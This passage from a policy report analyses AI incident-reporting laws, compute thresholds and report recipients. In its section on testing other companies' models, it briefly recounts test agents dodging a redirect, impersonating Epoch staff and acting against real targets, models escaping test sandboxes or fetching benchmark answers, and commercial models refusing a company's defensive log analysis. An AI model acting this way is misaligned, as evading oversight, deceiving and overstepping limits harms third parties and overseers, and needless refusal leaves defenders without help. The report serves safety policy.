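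The threshold will get cheaper to cross, however, because the law fixes the number of operations and not their price. If the cost of an operation halved every two years, the cost of crossing the threshold would fall from $139 million to about $35 million in four years. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* reports that only a handful of models now exceed 10²⁶ operations, and that analysts project about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, nearly doubling each year between those dates. These projections are for models, not developers, and the largest companies may train most of them. Even so, the duty to report will probably spread to smaller companies without new legislation.

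### How California could move the line

SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to review the law's definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer every year. The State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code* lists the department's first recommendations as due by 1 January 2027. The department must consider whether a company can tell before training if the law will cover it, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. Revenue and computing power are fairly predictable, since a company can estimate both in advance. They are harder to verify, because an outsider can rarely check how much computing power a private company has used.

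The department can only recommend changes, and the obvious one is to raise the threshold to keep pace with the largest models. If the legislature did this, it would spare smaller companies, but a new model as powerful as the best of 2026 could fall outside the duty. The legislature partly anticipated this problem when it passed the law, finding that models from smaller companies might one day pose catastrophic risks and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time". *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, still treats the choice of which companies to cover as an open question.

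### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets a threshold ten times lower. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, an amount that would cost about $14 million at the H100 prices above. The European Commission can also designate a model below that level as posing systemic risk. Article 55 requires providers of models in either group to report serious incidents without undue delay to the AI Office, which is part of the Commission.

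The *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), which companies may sign to show that they comply with the EU AI Act, sets fixed deadlines for reporting without "undue delay". A signatory has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten days for a death and 15 days for other serious harm. The deadlines for the worst events on this list are therefore shorter than California's, but the deadline for a death with no continuing danger is longer than New York's.

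The code allows small firms simpler ways to comply, but Article 55 has no exemption for size. The fines may also weigh more heavily on small firms. In the text adopted in 2024, the maximum for a provider of a general-purpose model is 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with €5 million in annual turnover would need three years of sales to cover €15 million. The Commission must keep any fine proportionate, so it would be unlikely to impose the maximum, but a small provider in Europe faces a possible fine that its American counterpart does not.

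The AI Act also has a separate reporting duty for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. This duty depends on what the system is for, with no threshold for computing power or revenue. Once those rules apply in full, a team of ten that builds such a product on an open-weight model will have to report serious incidents in Europe, even if the American state laws don't require it to report.

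### Proposals in Congress

The United States has no federal law that requires frontier developers to report incidents. Crowell & Moring note that a Trump administration executive order created a voluntary regime for frontier models but left the director of the National Security Agency to set the computing threshold.

Members of Congress have made three main proposals, which the AI policy publication Transformer described in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, and none would override stronger state laws, so states could keep their deadlines and thresholds. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act divides developers into three categories, while state laws use two. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require government approval before a company releases an advanced model. A discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act would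 make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, which would make a legal privilege for near-miss reports more important.

The Next Web reported in October 2026 that a bill Anthropic had been circulating would override some state laws. Anthropic called the wording of that provision "not precise enough" and said it would rewrite it. A small frontier developer's duty to report exists only in state law, so it could depend on the new wording.

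Each state allows its agency to designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose incident-reporting standards are at least substantially equivalent to its own. A developer may then declare that it will follow the federal standard instead, and it violates state law if it breaks that standard. Voluntary federal guidance could therefore become binding on developers that choose this route. Illinois accepts a federal standard only if it also requires independent audits. New York requires a copy of every report that a developer files with the federal government under such a standard. California doesn't require copies, so it could receive less information about incidents than it does now.

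### A comparison of 24 countries

In an assessment of 24 countries led by Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026), fewer than 30% (at most seven) had relatively stable arrangements for "Risk incident reporting and near-miss sharing mechanisms", one of 22 indicators. The assessment used public information up to 31 August 2026 and appears in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, a report for the World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing.

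The number with a working system for near misses is probably lower still. The indicator combines near misses with incident reporting, so a country might score fairly well with a system that mostly collects reports of harm. The assessment also based its ratings of preparedness on published arrangements, which may produce few reports. On the other hand, the cut-off date came before the American agencies issued their practices on control near-misses in October, and the assessment could easily have missed a confidential scheme with little public documentation. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh warn against treating the results as a ranking or applying them to countries outside the sample.

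## Small developers whose models or agents can do serious harm

The American state laws tie the duty to report to the computing power used in training, which makes sense if dangerous systems are expensive to build. But a small organisation can end up with a dangerous system in at least five ways. It can train a model efficiently, modify an open-weight model, train a model on a stronger one's answers, give an agent wide permissions, or test other companies' models.

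### Training efficiently

A standard estimate of the computing used to train a language model is:

**operations ≈ 6 × active parameters × tokens**

Tokens are the fragments of words that a model reads, and active parameters are the ones it uses for each token. The Chinese company DeepSeek, in its December 2024 technical report on a model called V3, gave figures of 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens:

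6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) = 3.3 × 10²⁴

DeepSeek trained V3 with about 3% of the computing power set as the American threshold. It put the cost of the chip time at $5.6 million, excluding earlier research and experiments. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, a web page that pairs leading open-weight models with the first closed model to reach the same score, matches V3 with Claude 3 Opus, which Anthropic had released about ten months earlier. V3 shows that a company can build a strong model while staying far below the threshold, but DeepSeek had more than 2,000 chips and a large research staff, so it doesn't show that a team of ten could do the same.

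Training methods also keep improving. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, estimated that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. If that rate still holds, an ability that takes 10²⁶ operations today will take 10²⁵ after:

8 months × log₂(10) ≈ 27 months

Falling chip prices bring smaller companies over the threshold, but better training methods let them reach the same level of ability while staying under it. The largest developers will have much stronger models by then, but the older level of ability can still be dangerous. A model that can break into a clinic's network can still do so after a better one comes out, unless the clinic has improved its defences.

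### Modifying an open-weight model

Few small teams need to train a model from scratch, because they can download one that is nearly as good as the best. *How far behind is open-source AI?* puts the best open-weight model on its list, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai, 3.4 months behind the first closed model to reach the same score.

That figure comes from an index that combines many kinds of task. On a similar index, Epoch AI found an average gap of four months since January 2026. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, looked only at hacking. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports a gap of four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025.

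*How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found a gap of four to six months where the questions were public, but eight to ten where they were private. Public questions can end up in a model's training data, so the private tests are probably a better guide to how it handles new problems. Three months is therefore best read as the low end of the range.

Even the longer estimates leave little time. If the gap in cybersecurity stays at no more than seven months, then by about February 2027 anyone will be able to download a model as good at hacking as the best public models of July 2026. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, though one of the two models behind them was an unreleased prototype that open-weight models may take longer to match. Open-weight models can already do some hacking. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of the group's research,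 reports that one called GLM 5.3 turned published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users had received the fixes.

Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) notes that open-weight models have weaker safeguards, which users can remove. Some models have few safeguards to begin with. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the non-profit SaferAI gave GLM-5.2 a series of tasks in hacking and in biology with possible military or criminal uses, and the model refused none of them.

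A small developer can also weaken safeguards by accident. Qi, Zeng and colleagues found in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) that further training on ordinary, harmless data made models more likely to follow harmful requests. A team adapting a model to answer insurance questions may never think to test for this.

A downloaded model could do serious harm, as University of Toronto researchers demonstrated in June 2026. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) describes a worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine. Its decisions came from an open-weight model small enough to run on a single graphics chip. In 15 week-long runs on an isolated network of 33 machines, the worm spread to an average of about 20 machines, or 62%.

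That figure doesn't predict what would happen to a real company. The researchers had seeded the network with common weaknesses, which helped the worm, but they had given the worm no means of hiding. More important for reporting, the worm needed no account with an AI company, so no developer could have spotted it in usage logs or cut off its access. Earlier evaluations had rated models of this size as too weak for such attacks. Guan and colleagues think the results differed because the software around the model supplied knowledge that the model lacked.

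Criminals already use open-weight models. *CTO at NCSC Summary* (Whitehouse, 2026) quotes the UK's National Cyber Security Centre on attackers who work faster and more persistently by combining agent software with "cheap, capable open models" or with resold access to closed ones. Those attackers won't comply with a duty to report near misses, but the duty could bring in reports from an honest company whose modified model does something similar by mistake.

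### Training on a stronger model's answers

Developers can transfer some of a strong model's ability to a weaker one by training the weaker model on the strong one's answers, a technique known as distillation. Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues did this cheaply in *s1: Simple test-time scaling* (2025). They took an open-weight model with 32 billion parameters and trained it on 1,000 questions, each with reasoning and an answer from one of Google's models. On competition mathematics, the result beat o1-preview, which OpenAI had released only months before. The training took 26 minutes on 16 H100 chips:

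16 × 26 ÷ 60 = 6.9 chip-hours

At $2 an hour, that costs about $14. The low price is slightly misleading, because the open-weight model had already learned a lot of mathematics, and the 1,000 examples probably taught it to use that knowledge at greater length. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) found that models trained on ChatGPT's answers copied its confident style well enough to impress human judges, but closed little of the gap with ChatGPT on tasks that the training examples didn't cover.

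Distillation therefore seems to work best for a narrow skill that the weaker model already partly has. This is less alarming than a cheap copy of a whole frontier model, but some narrow skills are dangerous. Distillation is also hard to detect from outside. The stronger model's owner may notice an unusual stream of questions, but a regulator who looked only at the small team's chip use would see just seven hours of it.

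### Giving an agent wide permissions

A developer can create a serious risk without training a model. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) describes an agent, set up by one person, that had remote access to its user's computer and made changes that left the machine unusable. An agent with the same permissions on a hospital's server could shut down a ward by making the same mistake.

Such permissions are common. Matias and Zhang report that developers had released hundreds of thousands of tools for AI agents by early 2026. About half of the downloads were of agents designed to work in unconstrained environments, and most of those could take actions such as browsing the web or controlling a computer. Many were for finance and business operations. Downloads are a loose measure of use, since people abandon a lot of the software they try.

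The software around a model can also make it more capable. *Is the cheap model good enough?* (Bennett, 2026) describes a paper in which a small, cheap model ran in a loop, with some copies assigning work and others doing it. The loop raised the model's score on 100 hard programming problems from 84.2 to 93.0. Anthropic's much stronger Fable 5 scored 90.4 and cost $61.11 per pass through the problems, compared with $5.76 for the small model.

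The lead over Fable 5 is fewer than three problems in 100, and Fable 5 answered in a single call without a loop of its own. The rise of almost nine points matters more, because it came entirely from computing done while the model was in use, which a threshold on training computing doesn't count.

### Testing other companies' models

Outside evaluators, some of them tiny firms, may work under the most dangerous combination of conditions. To learn what a model could do for a criminal, they often give the strongest available models very hard tasks and internet access, with some safety filters switched off.

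The best-documented example is Trajectory Labs, a firm that was testing whether agents misbehave. In October 2026, its agents twice returned to Epoch AI's live website after the firm had redirected them to a copy. Neely recounts that the agents searched for hidden parts of the site, posed as Epoch employees using their names and job titles, and got back from the copy by finding the live site's IP address.

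Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* reports that there were three separate events and that the agents reached no private data. This was a near miss. Trajectory's own safeguard had failed, and the last protection was the security of Epoch AI's website.

No regulator had required the two organisations to publish their accounts. Both did so on the same day, and Trajectory described its own failures in detail. Epoch proposed three minimum standards for evaluators: informed consent before a test, active monitoring during it and full reporting afterwards.

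Neely concludes that each organisation was candid because it knew the other would publish, and that this did more than any law. He cites Lloyd's Register as a precedent, which insurers funded to find out which ships were likely to sink, decades before governments regulated shipping. The explanation is plausible for this case, but it depends on an unusual victim, since Epoch studies AI and could recognise what was happening. A small charity whose website received the same visits might have noticed nothing, and Trajectory would then have had much less reason to speak. Also, nobody yet has money at stake in every agent test the way insurers did in every ship.

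Evaluators of all sizes had trouble in 2026. *Addressing Recent Incidents*, by the security firm Irregular, explains that one of the firm's tests used a fictional target company whose name turned out to match a real domain. The firm normally checks for such overlaps. Because the agents could reach the internet, the real domain became their target.

AISI had a more serious incident. Its *Incident Report* describes a routine cybersecurity test in which agents, in a small number of runs, took sustained and unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. AISI paused its riskiest cybersecurity tests and resumed most of its work around the beginning of October. By then, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), it had tightened internet access, introduced monitoring during tests and reconsidered how it designs them. Several AISI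 teams worked on this, with help from the National Cyber Security Centre. A ten-person firm that depends on testing contracts could hardly stop for a month or more, and it has no national agency to call on.

ComplexDiscovery, a trade publication, warns against treating that summer's incidents as a single repeated failure. OpenAI's models exploited an unknown flaw to get out, Anthropic's and Meta's were connected to the internet by mistake, and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 fetched benchmark answers from GitHub because a list of permitted websites was too loose. The mistaken connections and the loose list are ordinary configuration errors, which a small team is at least as likely to make as a large one.

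### The case for looking at what agents can do

State laws would cover almost none of the small organisations in these examples. In an October 2026 memo on New York's RAISE Act, published by Cornell University's Citizens and Technology Lab, Matias and Zhang argued that thresholds based on computing power cannot account for agents. They want criteria based on how independently a system acts, what tools it can use and where it is deployed. Under those criteria, a model that drafts emails for a person to check would matter less than the same model with a company's bank password.

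They also want reporting to cover the whole supply chain, because the publisher of an open-weight model can't see what downloaded copies do. Suppose an agent nearly deletes a dental practice's appointment records. The practice knows what it almost lost, the firm that built the agent knows what permissions the agent had, and the company that hosts the model may have the transcript. The publisher may be able to correct the model, but only if one of the others reports the near miss to it.

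The memo's remaining arguments are about the quality of reports. Training by reward can teach a model to mislead the people who test it or investigate an incident, and scientists have no reliable way to prevent this. No standards exist for describing AI incidents, so reports will be hard to compare. The RAISE Act also gives some organisations a reason to avoid reporting. Matias and Zhang propose to counter this by making reports easier to file and setting strict rules on conflicts of interest.

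Supply-chain reporting is difficult when nobody knows who is in the chain. Transluce's *Incident Investigations*, a series by a non-profit that traces agents' activity on the public internet, lists the model and the operator as unknown in two of its five cases. In another case, Transluce identified the models, some of which were open-weight. They had tried to register with the US Environmental Protection Agency and to get past checks meant to keep bots out, apparently while being tested on public benchmarks. Transluce found no sign that they had succeeded. To report the visits, the agency would still have needed to know who was running the benchmarks.

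### The case for keeping a line on computing or company size

Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler make the best case for compute thresholds in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). They argue that training compute, the amount of computation used to train a model, is the most suitable measure available for deciding which models deserve a regulator's attention. Their reasons are that it rises with a model's abilities and risks, it is quantifiable, companies can estimate it before training starts, and outsiders can in principle verify it.

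Autonomy has none of these practical advantages. A company can truthfully say that a person approves every action its agent takes, even if that person clicks "approve" 400 times a day without reading. An inspector would have to watch the employee at work to decide whether the agent is autonomous. Computing power is easier to check for a regulator who can demand the bills for chips and electricity, although journalists and rivals can't demand them.

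In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argue for regulating the company as a whole. They argue that much of the danger comes from how a company secures, tests and uses its models, and that thresholds for individual models quickly go out of date. They would therefore select companies by a measure such as spending on AI research, which would also spare small companies the cost of compliance.

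The worst known incidents of 2026 fit that view fairly well, since they began in internal tests at OpenAI and Anthropic. But those companies keep and search their transcripts, and reporters watch the companies. A small developer's incident is more likely to be among Transluce's unknowns, so the public record probably understates what happens at small companies.

Arithmetic gives the defenders of a simple line a stronger argument. Suppose that 20,000 small companies build agents, and that 20 of them have a system that could do serious harm. A test that identifies 90% of the dangerous systems and wrongly flags 5% of the safe ones would give:

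Dangerous companies flagged: 0.90 × 20 = 18

Safe companies flagged: 0.05 × 19,980 = 999

Fewer than 2% of the flagged companies would be dangerous. If every flagged company had to pay for a yearly audit, nearly all the money would be wasted, and some harmless companies might close.

A duty to report near misses is much lighter. A company that has no near misses files nothing. Its main cost is the logging and monitoring needed to notice one, which a company whose agents can move money should have anyway. The objection is therefore a good reason to require audits and published safety frameworks only from large developers, but a weaker reason to excuse small ones from reporting. Heim and Koessler themselves describe computing power as an imperfect proxy, suitable as a first filter but not as the only basis for deciding what a company must do.

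### Five thresholds compared

The table treats each threshold as if it were the only one in force.

| Threshold | What it misses | What it catches needlessly | Who can check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power | Agents built on other companies' models; efficient and distilled models | A very large model that only its researchers use, offline | A regulator with access to bills and records |
| Revenue | Small evaluators; start-ups with rich investors and no sales | A large retailer whose only AI recommends shoes | Auditors and tax authorities |
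| Tested capability | Skills that the test fails to bring out; weak models with dangerous permissions | Models that defenders need | Specialists with access to the model |
| Access and permissions | Stolen weights; a capable model before anyone connects it to anything | Office assistants that can send an email, if the rule is too broad | The developer and its customers, from settings and logs |
| Number of users | Internal tests; an agent with one powerful customer | A popular chatbot that can't act on anything | Hosts and app stores, but nobody for downloaded copies |

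The needless catches in the third row are a real concern. When Hugging Face investigated its own breach, commercial models refused to analyse the attackers' commands, according to the research firm Forrester. The company switched to GLM-5.2 on its own machines and went through more than 17,000 events in hours instead of days, without letting the stolen credentials leave its systems. GLM-5.2 also refused nothing in SaferAI's test. A capability threshold would treat Hugging Face, which used the model for defence, much like a company that might misuse it.

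Capability tests also cost money and go out of date. Bennett's example shows that a developer can raise a model's score by almost nine points out of 100 without changing the model, so the regulator would have to test each product as well as the model inside it.

The Hugging Face breach, Trajectory's test and the agent that disabled its user's computer show how the five thresholds differ. A threshold on the number of users would have covered none of these incidents, because none involved a product with customers. A threshold on computing power or revenue would have covered only OpenAI. A capability threshold would have covered OpenAI and, if it applied to whoever runs a strong model, Trajectory. Only a threshold on access clearly covers all three incidents.

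Its weakness is vagueness, which a legislature can reduce by naming permissions instead of trying to measure autonomy. The rule could apply to any organisation that runs an agent able to do one of the following without a person's approval:

- run commands on computers that belong to someone else
- move money
- change or delete another organisation's data
- reach the open internet with its safety filters switched off

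A founder could answer those questions in ten minutes, and an inspector could check most of the answers against the agent's settings. Someone would still have to decide whether sign-off from an employee who approves everything counts as approval. The list also doesn't cover the theft of a frontier model's weights, or a model that shows dangerous abilities in a sealed laboratory, so the computing threshold would still have to apply to the companies that train such models.

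## Who receives the reports and how the lessons return

Whoever receives a developer's required near-miss report has to sort it, ask about anything unclear, remove the names, compare it with other reports, warn anyone else in danger, and tell the reporter what came of it. If any of these steps fails, other companies may learn nothing from the near miss.

### What happens to a report

The Confidential Close Call Reporting System for American railways is a well-documented example. It began as a pilot in 2007 and copies the aviation system. NASA handles the reports, and the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA), which regulates railways, pays for the work. *Better Communication of Safety Information Could Improve the Close Call System* (2022), an audit by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), describes each step a report goes through.

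A train driver who has broken a speed limit typically has three working days to report it. A NASA analyst with long railway experience reads the report within three to five days. If the danger is urgent, the analyst phones the railway at once. NASA later sends every accepted report, without names, to a review team at the railway. Managers, union representatives and FRA inspectors sit on the team, which looks for the cause and recommends a fix.

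Some teams spend much of their time deciding who qualifies for protection. At one railway, 8 to 10% of reports concerned events that managers already knew about and might punish, and the team spent most of its meetings deciding whether those reporters had met the deadlines for protection. It also spent a lot of time deciding whether events counted as close calls, because the definition was vague. An AI scheme could have one official decide who is protected and keep those decisions out of meetings about causes.

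Follow-up questions often go unanswered. Over about a year to March 2022, 73% of reports needed a phone call to fill gaps, and 60% of the calls succeeded:

0.73 × (1 − 0.60) = 0.29

Roughly 29% of reports went to the railways with information missing. One passenger railway received a report that read, in full, "I was speeding." Follow-up calls can fail because staff may ignore unknown numbers, and safety rules often forbid them to use a phone at work. An AI developer can attach logs, which let the analyst answer many questions without a call. But the analyst can't learn from logs why an engineer thought an alert was harmless, and so still needs a way to reach the engineer.

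Protecting the reporter's identity also causes delay. NASA waits 30 to 90 days before sending a report to the review team, which would often be too slow for AI. If OpenAI had reported the takeover of its internal service on 4 July, a 30-day wait would have kept the details from other developers until 3 August, three weeks after the attack on Hugging Face ended. An AI scheme would need something like the urgent phone calls NASA makes to railways, typically within five days.

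NASA's analysts label each report using a set of about 2,000 codes and add it to a database, which held more than 17,500 reports by September 2022. They can then look for patterns across railways. In December 2021, after several reports of drivers relying too heavily on automatic train control, NASA sent a warning to every railway in the scheme.

Railways outside the scheme heard much less. Most of NASA's quarterly newsletters were on neither agency's website, and nobody published the successful fixes that railways described at an annual meeting. One commuter railway, for example, had added platform markers so that trains of different lengths stopped with every door at the platform. GAO later confirmed that the agencies had put the newsletters online by May 2023 and published a first collection of successful fixes in 2024.

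Replying to the reporter is the hardest step to combine with secrecy. NASA destroys the original report, so nobody can write back to the train driver who sent it, and the driver may learn the result only from a newsletter or a change at work. One large freight railway told GAO that its own system encourages reporting because staff quickly see results. The Japanese hospitals that made visible use of reports also received more of them. An AI reporting scheme could give each reporter a random case number and post progress under it, so they could follow the case without giving a name.

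### The arithmetic of pooling

Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* quotes Caroline Jeanmarie of the Future Society, an AI policy group, who argues that companies could investigate root causes if they saw several incidents together. Small developers would gain the most, because each sees few incidents on its own.

Suppose that one kind of near miss occurs 0.2 times a year at each small developer. One firm waits five years on average for it to happen, and ten years to notice it if it notices only half of such events. Forty firms together have:

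40 × 0.2 = 8 near misses a year

If they notice half and report 31% of those, a shared pool receives:

8 × 0.5 × 0.31 = 1.24 reports a year

The 31% comes from the survey of Chinese operating-room nurses and is probably too high, because it is a share of nurses, not of near misses. Even at that rate, the pool would get its first report after about ten months on average and its third, about the fewest that could suggest a pattern, after almost two and a half years. Doubling the share of near misses reported would help as much as recruiting another forty firms, and might well be cheaper.

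Pooling works only if the firms' systems fail in similar ways. Suppose instead that the forty firms use eight different kinds of agent, with five firms to each kind, and that a lesson about one kind is useless for the others. Each group would then produce:

5 × 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.31 = 0.155 reports a year

That is one report every six and a half years, not much better than the ten years a firm would wait on its own.

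The incidents of 2026 give mixed evidence on this condition. Test agents reached the internet at OpenAI and Anthropic for different reasons, yet OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to find its own break-ins. A report can therefore show a company what to look for even if its systems failed for a different reason.

Small developers may share more faults with one another than large ones do, since many build on the same few open-weight models. But their customers and their agents' permissions vary widely, and nobody appears to have measured how much their near misses overlap. Whoever receives the reports could measure this if the form recorded the model version, the agent software and the agent's permissions.

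### Patient Safety Organizations

American hospitals have had a legal framework for pooling reports since 2005. A Patient Safety Organization (PSO) compares reports from different hospitals, returns advice, and can contribute to a national network of databases.

In 2025 HHS OIG, whose inspectors had measured how much harm hospitals miss, examined this system too. *The Patient Safety Organization Program* concludes that PSOs had helped some hospitals but that the programme had fallen short on national learning. One reason is that definitions of harm vary widely, so events are difficult to add together. If one hospital files a wrong dose caught at the bedside as a medication error and another files it as a near miss, a search for either term finds only one of them. Another reason is that legal uncertainty deters some hospitals from sharing data.

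The same inspectors found in 2019 that more than half of general hospitals worked with a PSO, so low membership is not the main problem. Hospitals with more than 50 beds have an extra reason to join, because the Affordable Care Act lets marketplace insurers contract with them only if they work with a PSO or have an approved alternative.

HHS OIG also criticised PSOs and hospitals for not working meaningfully with patients and families. The same mistake would be serious for AI, because customers and victims notice some events that developers miss. By March 2026 the agency in charge had acted on the recommendation to involve patients and families, and on another to clarify how the national databases protect and use the data. It had not yet aligned the programme with other safety work or adopted newer technology, such as AI, to improve the databases.

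Language models could reduce the problem of inconsistent definitions by comparing what reporters wrote instead of the categories they chose. But they can't recover details that nobody recorded, so an AI reporting scheme should still have a few agreed compulsory fields when it opens.

### Why most railways stayed out

The railway system has the common forms and codes that PSOs lack, but few members. In August 2022, 23 of nearly 800 railways took part. Calculated from GAO's figures, participation by type was:

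| Type of railway | Annual revenue | Number in the US | Taking part | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class I freight | $900 million or more | 7 | 0 | 0% |
| Class II freight | $40.4 million to $900 million | 11 | 1 | 9% |
| Class III freight | $40.4 million or less | About 750 | 13 | About 2% |
| Passenger | Any | 34 | 9 | 26% |

Even the figure for the smallest freight railways makes participation look broader than it was, because six of the 13 belonged to one holding company and had joined under one agreement. The 23 members together employed about 27,000 of the 117,000 staff who could have taken part.

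GAO interviewed 14 railways outside the scheme. Ten of them, including all seven Class I railways, said they already had their own reporting systems. Six were concerned about the protection from discipline, and three of those feared that staff would report mistakes just to escape punishment. Five thought the information came too slowly, and five worried about confidentiality. One small railway said it had so few employees and incidents that it could hardly keep a reporter's identity secret. A Class I railway objected that an FRA inspector sits on the review team and might use information from the reviews in later inspections. Fear of a confidentiality breach can evidently keep companies out even though GAO records no known breach.

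Union Pacific and Canadian Pacific helped start the pilot and then left. One former member told GAO that its close calls did not seem to be decreasing. This is a poor test, since a good reporting system can increase the number of known close calls. Another said that running two systems duplicated work. The Railway Age article *AAR* reports the industry's explanation that the railways that left found their own programmes more effective. Those programmes may be faster, but other railways learn nothing from them. Two small railways withdrew in September 2022 after changes in management.

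The large railways promised in March 2023 to join the reporting system, a month after a Norfolk Southern train carrying toxic chemicals derailed in East Palestine, Ohio. Norfolk Southern was the first to join, for some of its staff, according to the US Department of Transportation, which urged the others to keep their promise. The Federal Railroad Administration's *Participating Railroads* has 22 entries as of March 2026, up from 18 in 2022, counting the holding company once. Norfolk Southern, still listed as a pilot, is the only Class I freight railway among them.

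Seven of the eight member railways that GAO interviewed said the scheme had revealed problems they hadn't known about. But small members got very little from their own reports. One short-line railway had received a single report since joining in 2019, and a passenger railway that joined the same year had received five by February 2022.

The FRA's response is useful for small AI developers. From 2022 it paid the Short Line Safety Institute, a non-profit, to act as a shared review team for several small railways. Three had signed up by June 2022. Sharing a team saves staff time and lets reviewers compare reports from more than one railway. The FRA hoped that using an outside body would also ease worries about confidentiality.

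### The White House disclosure process

In September 2026, Axios' *Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* reported that the administration's framework for overseeing AI had no process for companies to report publicly on real-world incidents caused by unreleased models. The Super Intelligence Force tried to fill this gap on 9 October by demanding that companies disclose incidents.

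Curi and colleagues report that the demand applies to all AI companies but specifies no penalties. Companies would also be expected to tell those affected and the public, and to cooperate fully with federal and state law enforcement. These expectations make the demand a system for accountability. An engineer who read it would learn that prosecutors might see a near-miss report.

The force adopted its charter on 15 October, which started a 120-day period for deciding how the government should handle AI (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*). The period ends on 12 February 2027. Emil Michael, a Pentagon under secretary, is to design the reporting system. It should give early warning of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks (ways of getting round a model's safeguards) and other problems (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). No new laws or rules were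 discussed at the meeting.

The government soon softened its position on punishment. In October the force warned that it would not tolerate delayed notification, and *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) said the administration favoured using legal liability to enforce AI safety. At a meeting on 12 November, the force instead urged federal agencies to limit regulatory liability for 12 months so that companies would report voluntarily, according to Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*.

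The new approach is more likely to bring in reports of near misses, but a company can't safely rely on it yet. The force has only advised agencies to limit liability, and its advice does not bind courts or states. The head of the Federal Trade Commission, which can sue companies, helps lead the force. American aviation groups distrusted a similar promise from their regulator in 1975.

*AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that officials at the same meeting discussed how to get banks, energy companies and emergency services to report AI-powered attacks. Such reports could be valuable, since Hugging Face noticed the July attack before OpenAI did. But *Trump AI task force targets AI-powered cyberattack reporting* (Constantin, 2026) notes that the law behind cybersecurity information sharing was due to expire in December.

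Small developers have had little visible part in this. The force is developing its standards with the large companies that signed an accord with the White House. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) names OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX, which have agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December. Fortune (2026) reported in August that the White House would not publish its framework for testing models, so most of the industry didn't know which models it covered. According to Emergent, the protocols for reporting incidents were still in development in mid-November.

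### Five possible recipients compared

The ratings below are judgements about near-miss reports. A recipient that suits them badly may still be the right one for reports of deaths.

| Recipient | Trust | Technical skill | Security of sensitive details | Openness to small developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State emergency office | Medium: it may pass reports to other agencies | Probably low for AI | Medium: protected from records requests, but widely shareable | High in California, with weaker secrecy for smaller models |
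| Federal regulator, as proposed in Congress | Low: it could block a company's model | Potentially high | Depends on the law | Depends on the coverage threshold |
| Body without enforcement powers | Potentially high | Has to be built up | High if it stores little and limits access | High if its founders design it that way |
| Frontier Model Forum | High among members | High | Medium: recipients are competitors | Low: members only |
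| White House process | Low until the rules settle | High in cyber defence | Potentially high | Unclear |

State offices already exist and have a legal duty to receive some reports, but California's emergency office mainly deals with disasters such as fires and earthquakes. Separate state offices might also each see only some of the reports. If the forty firms in the example split their combined 1.24 reports a year equally among three states, and the states didn't share them, each state would receive one report every 2.4 years on average.

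A single federal regulator would avoid that, and it could afford specialists. Its power to block a model is a good reason to send it reports of serious harm, but that power also gives companies a reason not to report a near miss that nobody else saw.

The Frontier Model Forum probably has the most relevant expertise, since its members build the models, but it has no place for small firms that build agents on open-weight models. Another industry body is possible, since *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) reports that the director of national intelligence may let industry leaders set up a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards. Small developers would need seats on its board, or the largest companies could write the reporting rules to suit themselves.

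The White House can draw on the National Security Agency and has secure ways to handle secrets. Its gap in expertise is narrower. In early October, Geller (2026) noted in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* that the project did not include CISA, the civilian cybersecurity agency. CISA did help write the voluntary incident practices released later that month, but a defence official is still in charge of the reporting system. A start-up with foreign customers may hesitate to send its logs to the Pentagon.

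A body without enforcement powers looks like the best recipient for near misses, mainly because NASA has kept reporters' trust in two industries. NIST could fill this role, since it sets standards and doesn't punish companies. But it belongs to the Commerce Department, where the bills in Congress would also put the new regulator. The large railway's objection to FRA inspectors suggests that companies would want NIST clearly separated from that regulator. The body would also need a secure budget. NASA's funding from the FRA limits how many follow-up calls it can make about railway reports.

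Such a body could pay a non-profit to pool and review reports from small developers, as the FRA did for small railways. The reviewer could also help a founder without safety staff trace the cause of a near miss.

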